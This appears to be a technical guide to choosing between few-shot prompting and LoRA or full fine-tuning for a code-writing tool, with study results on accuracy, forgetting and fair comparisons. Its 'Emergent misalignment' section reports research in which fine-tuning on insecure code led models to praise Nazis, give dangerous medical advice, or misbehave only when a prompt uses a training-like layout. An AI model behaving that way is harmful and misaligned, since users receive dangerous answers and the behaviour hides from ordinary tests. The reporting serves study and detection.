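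The providers give similar advice. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* describes examples as a way to control format, phrasing and scope, and tells users always to combine them with clear instructions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends describing a project's coding conventions in the prompt, and gives no advice on few-shot examples. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, now filed under legacy material, covers the company's earlier reasoning models. As The Decoder reported, it recommended starting without examples, adding them as needed, and leaving out the phrase "think step by step".

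### When examples lower accuracy

Examples can make generated code much worse. In *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026) gave four models 230 Java and 230 Python tasks. They compared prompts with no examples, prompts with the same three general examples every time, and prompts with three examples retrieved from a public collection of 100,000 per language. They also varied the system prompt, the instruction that applies to every request. The shortest, at 21 tokens, was only a request for an executable method. The longest, at 117 tokens, added rules about the function's signature (its name, parameters and return type), invalid inputs, reasoning and edge cases.

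The table shows Pass@1 on the Java tasks in percent, with the shortest system prompt before the arrow and the longest after it:

| Model | No examples | Three fixed | Three retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 32.6 → 26.5 | 29.6 → 33.0 | 26.1 → 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.6 → 35.2 | 13.0 → 28.7 | 12.2 → 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 37.4 → 39.6 | 7.0 → 27.8 | 17.8 → 34.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.6 → 40.0 | 14.4 → 29.6 | 26.1 → 39.6 |

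With the shortest system prompt, three fixed examples cut the number of Java tasks that the largest model solved from 86 to 16. In Python, its score fell only from 23.9% to 23.0%, and the other models' scores barely changed. Cheng and Mastropaolo suggest that the Java examples introduced conventions that competed with what the larger models had already learned. Consistent with this, adding a single rule to follow the required signature strictly raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 7.0% to 17.0%. The examples may therefore have led it to write methods with the wrong signature, although the scores alone can't confirm that.

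Retrieved examples hurt scores less than fixed ones in the two largest models, but not in the 7-billion-parameter model. They rarely improved on prompts without examples. The best Java score with a single attempt, 44.8%, came from GPT-OSS-20B with retrieved examples, the longest system prompt and random sampling. Its best score without examples under the same sampling was 42.6%, a difference of five tasks.

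A team's own examples follow the conventions that its tests check, so they may well work better than general examples from elsewhere. The team should still test the prompt without examples and state the rules that the examples might contradict. Reducing the number of examples may not help. In *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026), the first example alone caused 86–100% of the total accuracy loss in three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters that process images and text. Two other small models lost almost no accuracy at the first example and got gradually worse as their outputs became malformed. If a score falls at the first example, the team should replace or remove that example. If parse failures increase as the prompt grows, shorter or fewer examples are more likely to help.

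### Copied details

*In-Context Collapse* attributes the sudden loss to copying, which Yang and colleagues also observed with invented word endings. Anthropic warns that its recent models attend very closely to the details of examples. This is useful for conveying a house convention but harmful when the examples share an accidental detail, such as status ranges that all cover a whole hundred.

Even a correct example can contain harmful details. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) added distracting material to logic problems in the prompt and shuffled their premises, while leaving the reasoning and the answers unchanged. With eight examples, accuracy on the hardest problems fell by 9.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 4.9% for Qwen2.5-72B. Stronger recent models stayed within about 2% of their original scores.

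The remedy is to vary whatever doesn't matter, such as the wording of requests and the width of ranges, and to delete anything the output doesn't depend on. If the model returns 400 to 499 for the error rate, the team can test for copying by replacing the client error rate example in the prompt with a redirect rate example and running the request again. If the wrong range changes to 300 to 399, the model is copying the nearest example. If it stays at 400 to 499, the model probably misunderstands the term, and a clearer rule is the better fix.

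### Choice and order

Changing the examples or their order can change the outputs. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Lu and colleagues on overcoming sensitivity to order, but note that most such research used older, weaker models. When they compared methods for selecting examples, they found little effect on overall accuracy in strong models. But as the Llama-3.1-8B errors show, many individual answers can change while average accuracy stays stable, and a team may care much more about some of those answers than others.

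Five examples can appear in 120 orders, so trying them all is impractical. The team can pick five orders at random, run the development inputs with each, and note which requests pass in some orders and fail in others. Those requests probably depend on something the prompt leaves unclear, and adding a rule to clarify it is a more lasting fix than finding an order that happens to work. Choosing the order with the highest score would mostly fit the prompt to the development inputs. Prompt optimisers, which automate the search for wording and examples, can overfit in the same way.

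### Reasoning that the code contradicts

A correct explanation doesn't guarantee correct code. Measuring how often the two disagree would require comparing the written steps with the finished function, requirement by requirement. Cheng and Mastropaolo did not do this, but they describe a related case. When they asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for a Java method that reads a stream of data into a buffer, the code was wrong, and adding the rule about the signature didn't change it.

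Only one of the five system prompts produced a version that passed the tests. That prompt told the model to think step by step and keep the reasoning private, but the longest prompt contained the same rule and its version failed. The passing version was identical to another failing version except that it left out a line setting a `position` field, which the reference solution doesn't have. It would still fail on streams that deliver their data in several parts, which the tests apparently didn't cover.

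The best protection is to have the model write its decisions in a form that a program can compare with the code. In the worked example above, the line that begins with "Counted" and one of the calls to `count` each contain a range. A short script can extract both ranges and reject the output if they differ. If the reasoning specifies null for an empty window, the script can also run the function on one to check. If a reasoning model doesn't show its reasoning, the script can take the range from the definition instead.

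This catches disagreements between the reasoning and the code, but not a mistake that appears in both. If both use 400 to 499, only a test with known statuses will reveal the error. Anthropic also recommends asking the model to verify its answer against stated criteria before finishing, and reports that this reliably catches errors in code. It makes an exception for Claude Opus 5, which already checks its own work and may waste tokens rechecking it. The team should still run its own tests on the result.

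## Fine-tuning on a small hand-written set, and how it fails

A fine-tuned model has to write the definition and the function without the worked examples in its prompt. Suppose the monitoring team now has 20 examples, each with a request, reasoning, a definition and a function. To train on them, the team has to prepare a file, decide which parameters to change and by how much, and choose when to stop.

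### The training file and the loss

The file uses the input-output records shown earlier. Each input should match the prompt the team will send later, including the specification and the description of `count`.

Training lowers a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct output a low probability. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, write the standard loss for one example in this form:

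```
loss(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1, ..., y_(t−1)),   t = 1, ..., n
```

Here x is the input, y_1 to y_n are the tokens of the correct output, and p_θ is the probability that the model with parameters θ assigns to the next token. A token with probability 0.2 adds 1.61 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds 0.11.

The sum covers output tokens only. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that leaving out the input keeps the model from learning to predict users' requests. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) calls this the usual choice and cites work in which including the input helped only when inputs were long and outputs short, or when there were few training examples. A team with 20 examples could try both, starting with the output alone.

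A low loss doesn't guarantee a correct function. Suppose an output has 150 tokens and the model gives the "5" in `[500, 599]` a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9. The total loss rises by 2.2, or about 0.015 per token, which is easy to miss in an average. But the model will probably write the wrong range. The team should therefore record the loss and also run its checks on outputs generated for held-out requests.

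### LoRA or full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning changes every number in the model's matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and adds the product of two thin ones:

```
W' = W + (α / r) × B × A
```

The rank r sets the size of A and B, and α scales their effect. If W is 4096 by 4096, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A is 16 by 4096 and B is 4096 by 16, so LoRA trains 2 × 16 × 4096 = 131,072 numbers, or 1/128 as many. B starts as all zeros, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins.

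The saving in computation is smaller. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a training pass over an N by N matrix takes 3N² multiplications and additions per token with full fine-tuning and 2N² + 6Nr with LoRA. For the matrix above, LoRA therefore needs 67% as many operations as full fine-tuning.

A low rank doesn't stop the model from memorising a small training set. The lab cites an estimate that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and puts the information in typical training text at about 1 bit per token. Twenty outputs of 150 tokens would then contain about 3,000 bits, while the added parameters for this one matrix could store 262,000 bits.

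The lab's finding that LoRA can match full fine-tuning applies to small and medium-sized datasets and depends on suitable settings:

- Add matrices to every layer. A language model alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. LoRA on the attention layers alone did worse, even with the same number of trained parameters.
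- Set α to 32, the value the lab used throughout and could not improve on.
- Use a learning rate, which controls the size of each update, about 10 times the best one for full fine-tuning. For runs of fewer than about 100 updates, the lab suggests about 15 times, based on anecdotal evidence.
- Use small batches. A batch is the group of examples behind one update, and large batches raised the loss more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

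With 20 examples in batches of four, each pass through the file makes five updates, so even ten passes is a short run. The lab's experiments used far more data (one of the smaller ones had 10,000 examples), so these settings are only a starting point. LoRA is still the better default for this team, because the server can apply the added matrices to monitoring requests and use the original model for all other requests.

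### When to stop

Published results differ on how many passes to make over the training data. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. With 5,000 examples, the held-out loss was lowest after about two passes and then rose, fastest in the smaller model. Task scores were noisy and sometimes peaked after four passes. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), models could train on the same data 64 times before the held-out loss got worse. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for examples with long written-out reasoning, repetition kept helping until the model predicted nearly every token of the training examples correctly.

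The team has to find the right number of passes for its own data. It can save a copy of the added matrices after each pass and run the checks on each copy's outputs. With only 20 examples, it can use the five-round cross-validation described earlier. The team scores the held-out examples after every pass, picks the number of passes with the best total across the five rounds, and trains on all 20 examples for that many passes. Comparing three learning rates this way takes 15 short runs, and the team still has to test the final model on new requests.

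### Twelve examples among 68,000

Nair and colleagues tested what a handful of examples can add to a much larger training set. Their model, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral that they had fine-tuned to replace a prompted GPT-4, turned plain-language requests into automated workflows. One customer wanted requests from its own product to produce workflows that used its own functions instead of competitors'. Nair and colleagues had 12 examples for training and four for testing, and tried three ways of adding the training examples to 68,000 general ones:

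| Customer examples added | Similarity, customer's requests | Parse failures, customer's requests | Similarity, general requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0% | 0.72 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0% | 0.73 |
| 64, reworded and with added context | 0.53 | 0% | 0.71 |
| 64, also with a tag in the request | 0.65 | 8.3% | 0.72 |

Adding the original 12 examples made almost no difference, probably because they made up only about one in every 5,700 examples. Nair and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase the requests, which increased the 12 examples to 64. They also gave each example a description of the steps, a list of the functions in the workflow, a fixed instruction and several similar worked examples as context. Similarity rose to 0.53.

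Since they paraphrased only the requests, the 64 examples presumably still contained 12 different workflows, each repeated about five times. The experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from the repetition, the varied wording or any part of the added context. Training on the 12 original examples five times each, with no other change, would have shown the effect of repetition alone.

The tag named the customer's product, so that the model would prefer the product's functions only for requests from that product. Similarity rose by another 0.12, which over 12 test requests is equivalent to between one and two workflows going from completely wrong to completely right. The 8.3% parse-failure rate is one workflow out of 12. Nair and colleagues describe 16 paraphrased test requests, but their table lists 12. If each of the four original requests has the same number of paraphrases, a change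 on one of them could raise the average by at most 0.25. The jump from 0.07 to 0.53 must therefore involve at least two, but its exact size means little.

Nair and colleagues also collected 91 further requests from the customer and judged the resulting workflows by hand. The tag worked better at the beginning of a request than at the end. In one example, a user wanted to save a signed agreement to Google Drive. The model without customer examples called `CreateHook`, a function that doesn't exist, while the model with customer examples used the correct function and parameters.

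### How the output goes wrong

A fine-tuned model can fail because training changed it too little or because it memorised the training examples. The team can tell the two causes apart by running the training requests through the model. If it gets those wrong, the team should try more passes over the data, a higher learning rate or, in a mixed training set, more copies of the relevant examples. If it gets them right but fails on new requests, it has probably memorised the training examples.

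A fine-tuned model can memorise a link between one phrase and one piece of code. If every training request for a share contains the word "rate" or "share", a colleague who asks "what fraction of requests failed on our side" may get a function without the check for an empty window. The team can test for this by rewording its training requests and by changing one detail at a time. For example, a model that has memorised the client error rate may write code that counts statuses 400 to 499 when asked for the "rate of not-found responses", which should count only 404. More passes over the same examples would make this worse. Examples with different wording and narrower ranges are more likely to help.

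Similar functions are another source of errors. Nair and colleagues found that their model confused the functions of competing services, such as Outlook and Hotmail, and sometimes invented operations. The monitoring library would have the same problem if the team added a second function, `countStarted`, for requests that have started but may not have finished. If 18 of the 20 examples call `count`, the model will probably use `count` too often. The team could write pairs of requests that differ only in which function they need, and describe both functions in every input.

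Fine-tuning also teaches the model the mistakes in hand-written examples. Suppose that 3 of 20 rate functions leave out the check for zero, and nothing in the requests distinguishes those three. The loss is lowest when the model leaves out the check with probability 3/20. About 15% of the generated functions will then lack the check if the software samples tokens according to the model's probabilities, though the error may never appear if it always picks the most probable token. The result is worse if all three faulty examples are about redirects, because the model can learn that redirect functions don't need a check. Correcting a faulty example in a prompt takes effect with the next request, but a fine-tuned model needs another training run, so the team should run every training function through its checks before fine-tuning.

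### Training on facts the model did not know

A correct example can still do harm if it states something the model had no way of knowing. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trained Google's PaLM 2-S to answer factual questions, such as where a place is located. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer across ten different four-example prompts, with 16 answers sampled from each. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training set while keeping its size fixed.

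The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly linearly. After training on unknown facts alone, it answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly when Gekhman and colleagues stopped at the best point, but 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions that the original model had reliably answered, the longer training cut accuracy from 95.6% to 55.8%. Either stopping early or removing the unknown facts prevented most of this damage.

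In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in newer models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points, but it stayed stable when they left out the unknown facts.

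They also tested several remedies. Self-distillation penalizes the model when its predictions move away from those of a copy saved early in training. It reduced the loss of accuracy to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. LoRA did little better than full fine-tuning at any rank they tried. Training only the attention layers kept accuracy at 93%, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts. That could suit a team that wants to teach a format and supplies all the facts in the input, although it conflicts with Thinking Machines Lab's advice to train every layer.

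The damage seems to come from interference between similar names. When Kaplan and colleagues taught a model facts about invented places with city-like names, it started making mistakes about real cities. Random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost no errors, even with a million new facts. If the same is true of code, a house function with a common name like `count` is riskier than one with an unusual name, but neither study tested this.

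A training output should therefore contain only what the model already knows or can work out from the input. If an output defines the total as excluding automated health checks, but the input doesn't mention them, the model learns to add conditions nobody asked for. The team can avoid this by putting the rule in the specification included in every input.

### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can weaken abilities unrelated to the training examples. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.78 on a test of following instructions. With full fine-tuning on customer-support examples, its score fell to 0.73 after two passes and 0.34 after eight. Forgetting can also affect the narrow task. For example, a monitoring model that has become worse at following instructions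 might ignore the rule to write "not available" when `count` can't supply a quantity.

Joshi and colleagues found that the learning rate has a large effect on forgetting. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to choose software tools and fill in their arguments, which is close to writing calls to a library. Of two settings they compared, the one with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points less on this task but kept 9.27 points more on tests of other abilities. When the new task was science questions, choosing settings by that task alone gained 2.2 points on it but lost another 7.1 on the other tests. Forgetting mostly affected tasks in which the model writes something, such as code, while multiple-choice scores were comparatively stable.

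A lower learning rate isn't always enough. When Joshi and colleagues trained the model on bar-exam questions, the best compromise gained 23.3 points on the exam and lost 9.9 on other abilities. Settings that lost no more than 2 points elsewhere gained only 7.3. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) also found that simply lowering the rate hurt performance on the new task too much. It derives a limit on the forgetting each update can cause, proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the loss on that batch. Because the loss is usually highest at the start, it proposes adjusting the learning rate to the loss at each step. This fits Joshi and colleagues' observation that severe forgetting began early in training, so fewer passes would not have prevented it.

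Evidence on whether LoRA reduces forgetting is mixed. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics but also forgot less. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, however, instruction following declined just as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that LoRA learned less and forgot more when they trained a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text. Joshi and colleagues did not test LoRA.

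A more dependable remedy is replay, which mixes the new examples with text like the model's earlier training data. Marek and colleagues showed that the model can generate this text itself. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a hardware description language. To produce the replay text, they gave the original model only a start-of-text token and let it continue. During training, they penalized changes in the model's predictions on this text. This almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge, and the model still learned Verilog. Small models that had already been trained on very large amounts of text benefited less, apparently because they had little capacity left for new information.

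Mixing in general examples may also explain why Nair and colleagues' model kept its general performance, since the customer's examples were never more than 0.1% of the training data. The monitoring team could keep a few dozen ordinary requests, including some for unrelated code and some with strict formatting instructions, and compare the model's answers before and after training. The team needs only a few tests to choose its settings, since Joshi and colleagues found that three, covering general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choices as all nine of theirs.

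### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on narrow examples can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on similar insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

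How often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, used the same eight questions and training data on four models. GPT-4o rated the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers:

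| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered every score. Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so part of their decline came from fine-tuning itself. None of the four models showed a detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, so a team that tested only for ability could miss the change.

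Schreiber and Goldstein ran a larger replication in which models completed 240 unfinished sentences. They compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. GPT-4o became misaligned, but only two of the open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both of their training runs. Three others became misaligned in one of their two runs.

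In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early prevented misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. OpenAI's service, which is now closing, gave no access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Early stopping worked less well for reckless medical advice, because misalignment appeared too early to separate from learning the task.

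A model can also pass ordinary tests and still give misaligned answers in some contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When it was told to answer inside a Python template like those in the training data, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations afterwards didn't remove the problem. After fine-tuning, the monitoring team should ask some unrelated questions twice, once in ordinary language and once in the layout of the training requests.

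Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the training shifts the model towards a malicious character. Costa and Vicente add that it makes the characters a model can play less distinct and less consistent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the model's character changes generally. They measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training data in the original model's internal representations. After training, the closer prompts got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting the training data in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. This agrees with Dubiński and colleagues' finding that prompts resembling the training data bring out the misalignment.

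These experiments used thousands of examples, most of them deliberately harmful, so they don't show what one careless function in a set of 20 would do. A missing check for zero is also very different from a hidden security flaw. The risk is greater for a team whose hand-written code regularly handles passwords or user input unsafely, and someone should review such code before training on it.

Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Afonin and colleagues in which harmful medical or security examples led to misaligned answers 2–17% of the time. Examples of insecure code had no such effect in the prompt. A team that finds a harmful example in its prompt only has to delete it before the next request.

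## What comparisons with the same examples show

Suppose the monitoring team prompts a large commercial model with five examples, fine-tunes a small open-weight model on 20, and finds that the prompted model works better. That may be enough to decide which system to use, but it doesn't show that prompting is the better method, because the model and the number of examples also differed. Many early studies had the same problem, which is one reason their conclusions conflict.

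### Why early comparisons disagreed

By 2023, some researchers had concluded that prompting handles out-of-distribution inputs (those of a different kind from the examples) better than fine-tuning does. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues objected in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) that most studies had prompted a very large model and fine-tuned a much smaller one. A typical pair was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and RoBERTa-large, with 350 million.

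Mosbach and colleagues applied few-shot prompting and fine-tuning to the same seven OPT models, which ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They used 16 examples each time and repeated each experiment with ten random sets of examples. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The out-of-distribution test used sentence pairs with many words in common, which mislead a model that relies on shared words.

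The two methods did about equally well on in-distribution inputs, which came from the same dataset as the examples. The table shows the out-of-distribution results as average accuracy after fine-tuning minus average accuracy with prompting, in percentage points. The examples came from the RTE and MNLI datasets.

| Prompted model | Fine-tuned model | RTE | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B | 125M | −11 | −7 |
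| 6.7B | 6.7B | +12 | +9 |
| 13B | 13B | +11 | +8 |
| 30B | 30B | −2 | 0 |

The mismatched pair in the top row makes prompting look better. When the models were the same size, fine-tuning did better at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and the two methods were almost equal at 30 billion. Sixteen examples were also too few for some tasks. In recognising questions with the same meaning, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the more common answer, and most prompted models didn't either.

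Tuning effort can distort a comparison just as much. Ghosh and colleagues note that some studies favourable to prompting barely trained the fine-tuned model. Yin and colleagues (2024) made one pass through the data, and Awadalla and colleagues (2022) made two to five. In Ghosh and colleagues' own experiments, the median best number of passes was 7.5 for Llama-2 models, 12 for OPT and 37 for Llama-3.

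For a fair comparison, the monitoring team should prompt and fine-tune the same model with the same examples, put similar effort into tuning each method, and score both with the same checks. It should also count any labelled examples it uses for tuning towards the total for that method. Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 out-of-distribution examples were enough to pick the best saved version of a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model. A team with 20 examples doesn't have another 50, and if it did, it could put them in the prompt. Computation is harder to equalise, because fine-tuning needs a lot of it during training, while a long prompt adds some to every request.

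### Learning an invented grammar

Ghosh and colleagues used artificial grammars so that no model could have met the task in its training data. Part of one grammar looks like this:

```
A10 → 3 1            or  1 2 3
A11 → 6 5            or  6 4 5
A12 → 9 8 7          or  8 7
A14 → A11 A10 A12    or  A10 A11 A12
```

A program produces each string by starting with a single symbol and replacing symbols according to the rules, choosing each alternative half the time, until only digits remain. For example, A14 can become 6 5 3 1 8 7. A 7 always comes right after an 8, so no valid string contains 8 2. The models received only finished strings of about 50 tokens each, without the rules or any instruction.

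Ghosh and colleagues gave each model between 1 and 1,024 example strings and tested it on 1,024 new ones. They compared the new strings with near-misses, made by adding, deleting or replacing one token so that the string broke the grammar. The score is the chance that a random valid string has a lower loss than a random near-miss. A model that can't tell them apart scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The comparison is needed because the loss on near-misses also fell as the models saw more examples, so a low loss on valid strings could just mean that the model had learned to expect digits in roughly the right order.

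Fine-tuning did better in most models when the test strings came from the same grammar as the examples. Given enough strings, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. Prompting scores varied much more. To compare all 18 models, Ghosh and colleagues limited the prompts to 32 strings, the most that would fit in every model. These are the average scores:

| Models | Prompting, up to 32 strings | Fine-tuning, 1 to 1,024 strings |
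|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Mistral | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Llama-2 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| OPT | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Pythia | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3 | 0.59 | 0.88 |

The difference between the columns overstates how much a team with a small set, such as 20 examples, can expect to gain from fine-tuning. The fine-tuning averages include runs with 256 and 1,024 strings, where scores were close to perfect, which also makes the models look more alike. The gap between the methods widened as the number of strings grew. In Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, prompting stayed close to fine-tuning.

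It has good reason to try its prompt on several models, though. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored at least 0.75 with prompting, while Llama-3.1-8B, with 16 times as many parameters, scored below 0.6. Ghosh and colleagues also replaced the digits with letters, and then with tokens that rarely occur in training data. Prompting Qwen2.5-7B worked worst with the rare tokens, while fine-tuning was less sensitive to the change. A name like `status_range` consists of common tokens, so rare tokens are more likely to be a problem for a language with unusual notation than for a JavaScript library.

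Ghosh and colleagues put up to 1,536 strings, or about 77,000 tokens, in the prompt and found that adding more examples eventually stopped helping models with long context windows. Repeating the same strings in a prompt made the scores worse.

For the out-of-distribution tests, Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the grammar, for instance by replacing 1 2 3 with 1 3 2. Fine-tuning lost its advantage, and both methods did well only when a single rule had changed. This may not hold for ordinary language, since when Ghosh and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNLI, fine-tuning was better even on kinds of text missing from the examples. They suspect that some models had already seen MNLI during their original training, a problem the invented grammars avoid.

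The experiment differs from the monitoring team's situation in several ways. Ghosh and colleagues used base models, which have had no training in following instructions, and full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. The models wrote no reasoning. Most importantly, they had to infer every rule from examples. The monitoring team can state its rules in the prompt, much as one sentence could have given these models the rule that a 7 follows every 8.

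### Following instructions

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared the methods on the broader task of getting base models to answer users' questions. They used 3 to 4,000 question-answer pairs, either in the prompt or for fine-tuning, and scored the results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates the answers to a question and one follow-up from 1 to 10.

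With high-quality examples, prompting and fine-tuning scored almost the same on the first answer. The Decoder's *In-context learning proves competitive with LLM fine-tuning when data is scarce* reports that the two performed similarly with up to 50 examples. Prompting stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples, while fine-tuning kept improving with more.

Fine-tuning was clearly better on the follow-up question, and prompting with examples did worse than the base model without any. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prompted models had adapted too closely to the style of the examples. The examples also contained no follow-up questions. Adding one to each of three examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. Without examples, it had scored 5.17. Mistral-7B improved only from 5.55 to 5.68, the same as its score without examples. If colleagues often reply to the monitoring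 tool with requests such as "now count only status 503", the team should include such an exchange in the prompt and test it separately.

Some of the apparent benefit of examples came from the decoding settings. An earlier paper introduced URIAL, a prompt with three examples and a set of rules, and tested it at temperature zero with a repetition penalty. With those settings, Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on the first question without any examples and only 7.00 with URIAL. The score without examples depended heavily on the temperature, so a team that changes the temperature when it adds examples could easily credit the examples with the whole improvement.

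The content of the examples still mattered. Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 with a six-example prompt. When Zhao and colleagues moved each answer in the prompt to a different question, the score fell to 2.13, even though all the correct answers were still there.

### Drawing conclusions from stated facts

A model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" may be unable to answer "Who is A's son?", even though it can answer easily when the sentence is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this kind of failure in Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used invented facts, so the model couldn't know the answers already:

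| Training material | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 examples about fictional celebrities | Name the person from the description, after seeing the name first | Prompting nearly perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| 100 comparisons of nonsense objects, each in 10 examples | Reverse the comparison | Prompting somewhat better |
| 69 pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" | Draw the conclusion | Prompting much better |
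| 2,200 short documents about 110 categories with nonsense names | Reversals, deductions and facts about barely described categories | Prompting moderately better overall |

The near-zero result is worse than random guessing, because the celebrity test offered only four names. During fine-tuning, the model had learned to write certain celebrities' names after their descriptions, and it chose those names even when the description was of someone else.

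Prompting didn't outperform fine-tuning on every test. It brought almost no improvement on the barely described categories. With a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, it did worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including the deductions. It also did much worse on the celebrity test when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the names with nonsense words, which fits Ghosh and colleagues' finding that prompting is sensitive to unfamiliar symbols. The comparison was also inexact for the largest datasets, where the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents because longer prompts seemed to confuse the model. Prompting's advantage there is more impressive because it used less data.

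Lampinen and colleagues then used prompting to improve the training data. They gave a language model the original material and asked it to write out what followed. For instance, it could write "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax". In another prompt, they included the whole dataset and asked for conclusions that connected different documents. Fine-tuning on the original and added text together improved results greatly and often worked better than prompting. Generating the added text requires more computation before training but no more hand-written examples.

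The monitoring team could do something similar with its redirect-rate example by having a model reword the request, write the definition from the function, or state what the function returns for an empty window. The team would have to check these additions as carefully as its hand-written examples.

#### A procedure learned from a few examples

One of Lampinen and colleagues' smaller experiments is closer to writing code. They invented a procedure that transforms mathematical expressions and showed the model pairs like this one:

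```
input:   (log(x,39)) * (64**x)
output:  (64**x) * (log(x,39)) + (log39log39(x)) * (x**64)
```

The output contains the two factors in reverse order, plus the product of their transformed versions. For example, `64**x` is transformed into `x**64`. The test expressions combined function types that the model had seen separately but never together. Prompting generally did better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but it changed little as their number grew, while fine-tuning improved steadily.

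Fine-tuning scored lower even though Lampinen and colleagues used additional examples to choose its learning rate and stopping point. However, they scored outputs with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest common subsequence and would barely penalise a wrong exponent, so the result doesn't show which method got more answers entirely right.

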